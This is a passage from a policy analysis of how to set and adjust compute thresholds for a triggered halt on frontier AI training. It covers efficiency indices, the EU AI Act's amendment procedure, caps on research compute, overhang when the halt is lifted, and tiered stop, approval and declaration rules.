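Sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency are harder to allow for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by 7.2x, or nearly two years of progress at 3x a year. Another invention with the same effect would shrink a tenfold margin to 1.4x at once, and the schedule would not adjust for it.

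An index would eventually catch up with a jump in efficiency. Every three months, assessors would find the least compute that any recipe on file needs to reach a fixed result, and the regulator would divide the starting edge by the improvement since the halt began. If the compute needed had fallen 2.5-fold by the end of the first quarter, the edge would drop to 2×10^25. The regulator could still respond to a jump more than three months late, because the assessors need time to train and test their trial models.

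The measurements would also be rough, for the same reasons that efficiency factors are. An index gives companies a new reason to hide their methods, since any improvement a developer shows the assessors lowers the edge for everyone, including itself, so a developer with a much better recipe would do best to submit last year's. The index should therefore follow the best recipe the assessors have seen, not the average. It should also never raise the edge, because companies could then loosen the halt by submitting bad recipes.

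It makes sense to use an index for reporting first. Developers would have to declare runs above a second, lower line that moves with measured efficiency, and give the assessors their recipes. An error in that line would create some extra paperwork, and the reports would supply data for the index. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends a similar use for compute thresholds in general, as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

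### Who may change the number

Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary, in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

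The Commission does not seem to have used this power to change the number so far. The text of Article 51 with amendments up to 27 July 2026, almost two years after the act entered into force, still has 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improved 10x a year over that time, a model that took 10^25 FLOP at the start could be reproduced with about 10^23 at the end. The Commission can also designate models individually, which partly makes up for the unchanged threshold. It may also have felt pressure to raise the threshold, because developers are training more and more models above 10^25, and a company that wants fewer duties can argue that a threshold for unusually capable models should rise with the state of the art.

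This procedure would be too slow for a halt. In six months, algorithms would become 3.2 times more efficient if efficiency grows 10x a year, or 7.7 times if it grows 60x a year, so most of a tenfold margin could be gone before an agreed change took effect.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a much faster procedure. The Director-General, who heads the agreement's technical body, can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each member of the council, initially only the US and China, has a veto. If algorithms become 10x more efficient a year, they improve by a factor of 1.2 in 30 days, so the council has time to deliberate without losing much of the margin. But a single government can undo an emergency tightening by refusing to approve it, and companies would know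 which two governments to lobby. The article also doesn't prevent the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31, and a real treaty would have to explicitly allow or forbid this.

A new test result is the clearest case for such an order. If evaluators find that a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP has the trigger capability, the edge should fall to 2×10^24 FLOP that day under the tenfold rule. Neither a schedule nor a quarterly index would lower it that quickly.

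Companies can't set the compute band among themselves without legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US antitrust law could treat coordinated slowing as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A voluntary scheme would need government involvement, and possibly new legislation, before its members could agree on even the first step of a tightening schedule.

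The most robust arrangement is probably a schedule that lowers the edge by about 10x a year, with the index and emergency orders able to lower it further but never to raise it. A schedule matters a great deal when officials disagree or are busy with something else, because the edge keeps falling and anyone who wants it to stop has to make the case. In the EU, the threshold stays where it is in those situations, even as methods improve.

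### How low the edge can go

Eventually the edge becomes too low for anyone to enforce. The table shows how soon that could happen if the edge starts at 5×10^25 FLOP and falls as fast as algorithms become more efficient. The costs use MIRI's price of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. The times on 16 H100s use MIRI's assumed chip speed, which is about 2.5 times the speed in the running example.

| Lower edge (FLOP) | Cost of a run | Time on 16 H100s | Reached at 3x a year | At 10x | At 60x |
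|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^25 | $50 million | 100 years | Start | Start | Start |
| 10^24 | $1 million | 730 days | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 11 months |
| 10^23 | $100,000 | 73 days | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^22 | $10,000 | 7 days | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |

The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster that size cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. If the band's edge were 10^24 FLOP, the owner would have to run it for two years to break the rule, and few people would bother. If the edge were 10^22 FLOP, a week would be enough, and inspectors would have no reason to visit the site.

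The regulator could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues consider going down to eight H100s, but they expect even sixteen to be hard to enforce, and they are already unsure whether data centres with 1,000 chips could be found. These judgements assume a treaty under which governments track chips from the factory. A national halt without chip tracking would become hard to enforce at much larger cluster sizes.

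A very low edge would also stop many harmless runs. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, according to Scher and colleagues, and a university group can afford to train one. The Institute for Law & AI sees an advantage in compute thresholds because they spare small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers. A prohibition at 10^22 FLOP would remove that advantage.

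The tenfold margin leaves some time even then. When the edge reaches 10^22 FLOP, reproducing the trigger capability still takes 10^23 FLOP, or 73 days on sixteen H100s. Efficiency would have to improve another tenfold, using up the margin, before the dangerous training could fit into a week. That takes 2.1 years at 3x a year, one year at 10x and 6.7 months at 60x.

 

Barnett reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are harmless. Lowering the threshold restores the second condition, but only until dangerous models no longer need large clusters. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because a government can't make people forget a training method. Better techniques for training across many small clusters would make the threshold fail sooner,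 because a developer could combine several that are each too small to monitor. To counter this, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it.

The later dates in the table assume that efficiency improves at a constant rate for several years, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. A halt might slow that rate by preventing the large runs that produce training data for small ones. Even so, the prohibition probably shouldn't extend much below 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs should be monitored rather than banned. If the band's lower edge falls as fast as efficiency improves, it will reach that level in 11 months to 3.6 years. A halt that has to last longer needs some way to slow algorithmic progress.

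### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on decentralised training and on better AI chips. Their technical body would classify this research as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

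A list of approved methods backs this up. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Someone who secretly invented a better training algorithm could not use it openly in any run that large.

A triggered halt could use the list without the research ban. On the first day, the regulator would approve the methods already in use and require developers to use only those in runs above, say, 10^24 FLOP. Legal runs would then improve very little. This is much less intrusive than policing ideas, but new ideas would still accumulate and be ready to use when the halt ends, and the rule would do nothing about a developer who trains in secret.

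Research is harder to inspect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues propose interviews, checks on where researchers work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. They also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Barnett points out that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that a state may not let inspectors into its classified programmes even if it has nothing to hide. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviewing humans won't help much.

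The drawbacks are also large. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities, surrender the US lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative may be extinction. Such measures would be hard to justify for a halt of a few months over one hacking result, and probably unnecessary if the margin is wide enough. Barnett thinks governments would likely need some research restrictions to restrain AI for longer.

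### Capping research compute

The plan by Larsen and Dean limits what researchers can do by limiting their chips. Each company would log every job on its hardware, convert its use of different chips into a common unit, and classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable. An independent auditor would check the result. Capabilities work includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, and any internal use of AI models for these purposes. Safety research counts if it also improves capabilities.

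In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. A 15% cap would cut that about 4.3-fold. Larsen and Dean call their estimate of a year's delay rough, but a simple calculation shows how a cap could produce one. In the equation from Greenblatt described earlier, software progress is proportional to research compute to the power of 0.45:

(15 / 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

Progress would run at about half speed. If an intelligence explosion would otherwise have come a year after the cap began, it would take nearly two years instead. The cap would also reduce the number of AI models doing research, which this calculation leaves out, so the delay could be longer.

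The same arithmetic applies to the band. At half speed, an efficiency rate of 10x a year becomes about 3.3x, and the tenfold margin lasts 1.9 years instead of one. This longer margin may be the best reason to attach such a cap to a triggered halt, because without one the halt would free thousands of chips for experiments.

A cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to research loosens as the total grows, though. If a company's compute rises 2.6-fold in a year, as total capacity recently did by Epoch AI's count, 15% of next year's compute will equal 39% of this year's. To hold research compute steady, the cap would have to fall from 15% to about 6%.

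Enforcement depends on which compute counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean admit that such work is hard to define precisely, but think this matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has labelled as something else. That condition is hard to meet. A company could also hide some chips from the auditor, so Larsen and Dean want the disclosures running before any cap.

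AI Futures Project suggests a different limit, under which companies could use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. A halt would have to exclude the trigger model by name, or its developer could use it for research after nine months. Research depends on people as well as chips. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring during its pretraining delay, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

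Reallocation harms the public less than a research ban, because the chips can serve customers instead. In Larsen and Dean's example, the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a conditional version in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that resembles a triggered halt. The government would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and crossing one would trigger incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm from badly made regulation.

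Limits on compute may affect competition with China less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow it so closely. It concludes that the limits would cost the US part of its lead but probably not all of it. If that is right, slowing the leaders also slows the companies catching up, because they have fewer proven methods to copy.

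### Raising the edge again

At some point the regulator will want to raise the edge. Finke envisions raising a compute limit in gradual steps, each with its own condition. None of the treaties he surveyed, which include arms control agreements and the Montreal Protocol on ozone, sets conditions for ending once it has done its job. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early.

Finke ranks accuracy first among four qualities that a condition should have, followed by preserving national sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy is hard to achieve because companies with money at stake will try to satisfy the condition regardless of its purpose, while others may want to keep the limit after the danger has passed. He considers giving the decision to a council of experts, who could estimate the overall risk of catastrophe or judge whether researchers had solved a list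 of specific problems. Governments might not accept the council's estimate of the overall risk. Setting a condition is easier for a triggered halt, since it can concern one capability, such as whether safeguards reliably stop the trigger model from breaking into networks.

States would also want a right to withdraw. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that the remaining members have time to respond if an outsider starts building a frontier data centre. The figure is based on the fastest construction of such a data centre so far.

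Overhang determines how large each increase can safely be. Suppose a halt lasts a year, efficiency improves tenfold and companies end up with 2.6 times as many chips. If the regulator lifts the halt all at once, a developer can use 1.3×10^27 FLOP in the time it took to train the trigger model, with algorithms ten times as efficient, which would be equivalent to 26 times the trigger model's compute.

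Small steps prevent that jump, but they look smaller in raw FLOP than they are. The table starts after the edge has fallen to 5×10^24 FLOP during the year. The edge then doubles immediately and again every three months, while efficiency keeps improving 10x a year.

| Months after the first increase | Edge in raw FLOP | Equivalent with the trigger model's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
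| 3 | 2×10^25 | 3.6×10^26 |
| 6 | 4×10^25 | 1.3×10^27 |
| 9 | 8×10^25 | 4.5×10^27 |

After six months, the edge is less than a tenth of the trigger model's raw compute, yet a run at the edge would have 2.5 times that model's effective compute. Even a fixed edge relaxes the halt as algorithms improve. Each doubling of the edge raises effective compute 3.6-fold, just inside the fourfold interval at which Anthropic once promised to test its models. If efficiency were improving 60x a year, the regulator could raise the edge by only about 1.4x each quarter to stay within that interval.

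The first few steps need the most caution, because developers will have tested their new methods only in small runs. If a method's advantage grows with compute to the power of 0.4, as the transformer's did in small experiments, raising the edge tenfold would add an unexpected gain of 2.5x, while doubling it would add 1.3x. Evaluators should test the first models trained at each new level before the edge is raised again.

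Tightening the band in steps doesn't help against somebody who ignores it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this problem for Plan A, one of the longer-term regimes that Larsen and Dean want to follow their cap. If a violator can set off an intelligence explosion with existing chips and methods, even a few days' delay in detecting the violation could be too long. Scher and colleagues would let their council limit yearly chip production, which reduces the stock a violator could use. Destroying existing chips would lengthen the warning further, but Scher and colleagues don't think this is clearly worth losing what those chips can do.

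In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof objects to all pauses because they don't add the most time in the critical windows of capability. He would instead use adjustable limits on research compute and a tax on deploying the most capable models. Overhang supports part of his objection, since suddenly lifting a halt would rush developers through the capability levels where evaluators most need time. Keeping a cap on research compute while the band's edge rises would slow developers down at those levels, and the regulator could loosen the cap last.

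## How wide should the band be when the trigger fires?

The regulator has to set the band's lower edge on the first day of a halt, before anyone has inspected the rivals. If the band is too narrow, a rival can train a model comparable to the trigger model just below the edge while the public believes that such training has stopped. A band that is too wide forces developers to stop runs that could never have produced a comparable model.

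### Who pays for each mistake

A narrow band puts most of the risk on people who have no part in the decision, such as patients at a hospital whose network is hacked, while a wide band burdens smaller developers and their customers the most. The largest companies have to stop under either band, so a wider one affects them little and holds back competitors who might have caught up. A regulator should be a little suspicious if those companies lobby for a band that starts very low.

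Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warns that running expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model would put many startups out of business. An order to stop training would presumably hurt them more than the tests would.

How to balance the two mistakes depends on how bad the danger is. Suppose that halting one run for six months costs $10 million. Let p be the chance that the run would otherwise have produced a dangerous model, and D the damage that model would do. Halting the run is worthwhile if

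p × D > $10 million

To justify stopping a run, the probability p that it would produce a dangerous model has to exceed 1% if the damage would be $1 billion, but only 0.001% if the damage would be $1 trillion. Smaller runs are less likely to produce a dangerous model, so someone who expects worse damage will set a lower edge, even if they agree with everyone else about how likely a run of a given FLOP is to produce one. MIRI, which worries about extinction, would set the edge very low. A regulator responding to a hacking result that software companies can patch within weeks has less reason to set it that low.

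Wrongly halting a training run is easier to undo than wrongly allowing one, which favours a wide band. A developer can save a half-trained model and resume later, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights after someone has stolen or published them. But a very wide band makes each halt more expensive, so officials may hesitate to declare one when a test result is ambiguous.

### Building the edge from three margins

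The regulator can divide the trigger model's compute, C, by three separate margins:

lower edge = C / (s × r × g^t)

The margin s is the distance, in effective compute, between the trigger capability and the lower point where training should stop. It is needed because evaluators probably didn't catch the capability at the exact scale where it first appeared. The margin r is how many times more efficient a rival's methods may be than the trigger model's. The last margin, g^t, covers progress in methods over the t years until the regulator next revises the edge.

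Suppose s is 3, a rival is four months ahead in methods, and the next revision is six months away. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real halt. Four months is a third of a year, so r is g^(1/3), and six months of progress is g^(1/2). The table applies this to the trigger model's 5×10^26 FLOP, using the earlier low and high estimates of the efficiency rate and the planning figure of 10x.

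| Efficiency rate | s | r | g^t | Width of the band | Lower edge (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 7.5-fold | 6.7×10^25 |
| 10x a year | 3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 20-fold | 2.4×10^25 |
| 60x a year | 3 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 91-fold | 5.5×10^24 |

The highest edge is twelve times the lowest, although only the efficiency rate has changed. With these margins, the tenfold band used as an example so far is wide enough only if efficiency improves by about 4.2x a year or less.

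Setting s to 6, to match the sixfold buffer Anthropic once aimed for, would halve every edge in the table. Revising the edge after one month instead of six would raise the 60x edge from 5.5×10^24 to 3×10^25 FLOP, so a regulator who can revise quickly can let many more runs continue.

Four months is at least a realistic size for a gap between developers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. In hacking and other cyber tasks, the gap was six to seven months by October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But these gaps are in capability, which depends on compute as well as methods.

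The age of the trigger model's recipe could also account for four months. The model took 145 days to train, so parts of its recipe may be nearly five months old when the halt begins. A rival starting a run that day could use a more efficient recipe than the trigger model's, even if it were no more efficient than the company's latest one.

### Counting a margin twice

The regulator should multiply the margins only if they cover different things. If r comes from comparing a rival's newest model with the older trigger model, it already includes the progress made between the two. The regulator should then measure t in g^t from the newer model's date to avoid counting that progress twice. Estimates of catch-up progress also include some gains from distillation, so r shouldn't contain a second allowance for them. If assessors have already measured a developer's efficiency factor and used it to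 set that developer's limit, the regulator should leave r out of the calculation.

At 60x a year, mistakenly applying the four-month lead twice would move the band's lower edge from 5.5×10^24 to 1.4×10^24 FLOP, and runs costing as little as $1.4 million at MIRI's price would have to stop.

### How much do developers differ?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated developers' efficiency from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted scores on the MMLU-Pro benchmark to training compute, release period and developer. When a developer's models scored higher than compute and release period predicted, they converted the difference into a compute multiplier.

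By this measure, the most efficient developers get about 61 times as much from their compute as small developers typically do. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is about 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, that gap rises to 186 times, perhaps because some developers targeted mathematics.

Setting r to 61 would put the edge below 10^24 FLOP at 10x a year. That would probably be excessive, because the companies most likely to match a trigger model are other leading developers, which differ less from one another. The paper's main coefficients imply that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are within about 2.2x of one another, close to the r for a four-month lead at 10x a year. Among only the larger half of major developers' models, the spread grows to 6.6x, which would lower the edge at 10x a year to 8×10^24 FLOP. These estimates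 are imprecise and leave out reasoning models.

Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, which is reassuring, but that methods matter most for models some way below it. The band's lower edge concerns those models. Some developers can systematically make small models more efficiently than others. It is unclear whether their advantage would carry over to a dangerous capability, since many of the small models in the data scored poorly on the benchmark.

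Distillation produces even larger ratios. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on two difficult tests after about 610 H100-hours of training, compared with 1.46 million for Llama. That is a factor of about 2,400, but it leaves out the compute used to train the model's teacher, and the model started from Llama's weights. The separate limit on post-training and distillation suits such cases better than r.

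ChinaTalk puts the leading US companies' AI compute at roughly 16 times that of their Chinese counterparts. If their largest runs differ by the same ratio, a Chinese developer would be training with about 3×10^25 FLOP when an American one trained the trigger model. The 3x edge would allow that run, but the 10x and 60x edges would stop it.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies are better at finding efficient methods and attributes much of their progress to reusing the leaders' methods, data and model outputs. During a halt, they could still learn from the trigger model if its developer had already released it, so r should be larger for a released model than for one that has never left the company.

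### Testing the edges on real models

By MIRI's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, which would put both just below even the 60x edge. But gpt-oss-120B may be above it, because OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for its training, which comes to between 3×10^24 and 7.6×10^24 FLOP depending on the assumed speed of the chips.

R1 and gpt-oss-120B were both strong models for their size. DeepSeek described R1 as comparable on reasoning tasks to OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI thinks took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120B with o4-mini, but o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP too, so that comparison is weaker evidence of how a small run measures up to a large one.

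Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, from July 2025, allows a more direct comparison. It uses 22 billion parameters per token, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists smaller Qwen3 models as having trained on 36 trillion tokens. If the larger one did too, its pretraining took about 4.8×10^24 FLOP. It scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a month earlier, scored 146.2, and the error ranges overlap. If Gemini had been a trigger model, a regulator would have wanted the band to include Qwen's run. The width needed depends on Gemini's training compute, which Google has not published.

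DeepSeek's V4 models are a newer case. The abstract of the company's 2026 report gives 49 billion active parameters for V4-Pro and 13 billion for V4-Flash, each pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens. That comes to at least 9.4×10^24 FLOP for Pro and 2.5×10^24 for Flash. The 60x edge would cover Pro, but none of the three edges would cover Flash.

DeepSeek claims in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, matches leading closed models on many measures of reasoning. Flash beat the previous best open model at code and mathematics but was far behind Pro on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to Flash's smaller size. Setting the band's lower edge low may therefore matter more after a hacking result than after one about pathogens, where a small model may not know enough. But if Magic is right that it matched V4-Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute,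 a base model that capable takes only about 2×10^23 FLOP to train, and no lower edge considered here would stop it.

### How many models would each edge catch?

Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and gave compute figures for 25 of them.

| Lower edge (FLOP) | Models on the list above the edge |
|---|---|
| 6.7×10^25 | 2 of the 25 with a figure: Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 |
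| 2.4×10^25 | 13 of the 25 with a figure |
| 5.5×10^24 | All 33 |

Grok 4, which isn't on the list, would be a third model above the highest edge. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5×10^26 FLOP, the same as the trigger model. The count for the lowest edge is too low because the list doesn't cover models between 5.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates for another 22 models were too uncertain to place them above or below 10^25 FLOP.

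Far fewer runs would be in progress when a halt began. The earlier estimate was about six within a factor of 10 of the largest run. Kumar and Manning also forecast about 7 new models a year within a factor of 3.2 and 22 within a factor of 32, which implies about three and nine runs under way at any time, respectively. The 91-fold band is wider than any of these ranges, and the forecasts miss more models the further they are from the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 of which were in Epoch's database of notable models.

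### Tiers instead of a single edge

With a single edge at 6.7×10^25 FLOP, a run of 6.8×10^25 has to stop and one of 6.6×10^25 can continue without any checks. Nobody can measure s, r or g well enough to justify treating the two runs so differently. Several proposed treaties combine a prohibition with a lower threshold for licences or monitoring, and a halt could do something similar using the edges already calculated.

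| Planned training compute (FLOP) | What the developer must do | Finished models of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6.7×10^25 | Stop | Grok-3, Grok 4 |
| 5.5×10^24 to 6.7×10^25 | Wait for approval, then allow testing during the run | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| 10^24 to 5.5×10^24 | Declare the run | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

In the middle tier, the developer would submit its recipe and let evaluators run the trigger test on saved copies of the model. Since a model can gain abilities late in training, each approval should last only until the run's compute doubles. Even the largest run in this tier would then need no more than four tests between 5.5×10^24 FLOP and the end. This resembles the two-stage system that Transformer defends, in which compute determines which models are tested and the test results determine the restrictions.

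However, approval can't be a formality. Suppose efficiency improves 60x a year, and a rival four months ahead trains a model with 6.6×10^25 FLOP six months into the halt. That run would use about four times as much effective compute as the trigger model. Runs in the middle tier should therefore wait until the regulator approves them. A shortage of evaluators would then turn the tier into a ban, and small developers would probably be last in the queue. The regulator could reduce the problem by testing the developers with the most efficient recipes first and quickly approving runs that use old, well-understood methods.

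Declaration places very little burden on a developer, and the regulator would learn about models like V4-Flash before they were finished. If evaluators found that one of them was close to the trigger capability, the regulator could lower the middle tier's boundary.

### Starting wide, then narrowing

Tiers still need compute thresholds on the first day, but the trigger model's training compute may be unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published training compute for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index in September 2026. Grok 4's training run was still the largest of known size that month.

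Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of roughly 60. Epoch AI's list puts it at 6.4×10^25 FLOP. A separate Epoch AI estimate is that it trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which gives between 1.2×10^26 and 5.7×10^26 FLOP at the running example's chip speed. The data used by Mertens and colleagues, which relies on a third party's estimate, puts it at about 4×10^27 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 had triggered a halt, the edge at 10x a year could have been anywhere from 3×10^24 to 2×10^26 FLOP.

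Epoch AI treats its "speculative" compute records as accurate only to within a factor of 30, which is more than the factor of 20 between the 3x and 60x edges, though the uncertainty is much smaller for some models. Outsiders therefore can't say how many 2026 models each edge would have caught. An inspector inside the company could probably determine the trigger model's compute within days.

The rule could set a temporary edge for the first 30 days, such as 5.5×10^24 FLOP, and replace it once inspectors have better figures. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a training halt whose band starts wide and then narrows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the related point that monitoring must either start large or expand as methods improve.

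During those 30 days, evaluators could give the trigger test to smaller models that already exist, which would show whether an s of 3 is reasonable. Assessors could compare the rivals' recipes with the trigger model's. Suppose they find that the best rival is twice as efficient and that efficiency improves 10x a year, with five months left until the next revision. If s stays at 3, the edge becomes

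5×10^26 / (3 × 2 × 10^(5/12)) ≈ 3.2×10^25

Runs between 5.5×10^24 and 3.2×10^25 FLOP could then resume. The measured r already includes the first month's progress, so g^t covers only the remaining five months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to test new methods, so the rate might also be lower during a long halt. A regulator shouldn't assume this, because the halt also frees chips for experiments.

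Raising the edge after a month is an exception to the principle that it should only fall while the halt lasts. The original order should therefore say that the edge can rise once, on the basis of inspections, and never above 6.7×10^25 FLOP. It should also say what happens if the inspections aren't finished by day 30. A developer could escape the wide band by delaying the inspectors if it expired that day regardless, but if it continued indefinitely, a small company could lose months because the regulator was slow. A fairer rule would release developers that had handed over their records on time, unless inspectors had found a reason to keep their runs stopped. It would hold the others until they cooperated.

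The temporary band would cost fairly little compared with a long halt. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million at MIRI's price and takes 29 days on 10,000 chips at the running example's speed. A 30-day stop therefore wastes about as much computing time as the whole run needs, unless the developer can use the chips for something else. Because the public gets most of the benefit, the government could reasonably compensate developers whose runs it stops in the first month and later allows to resume.
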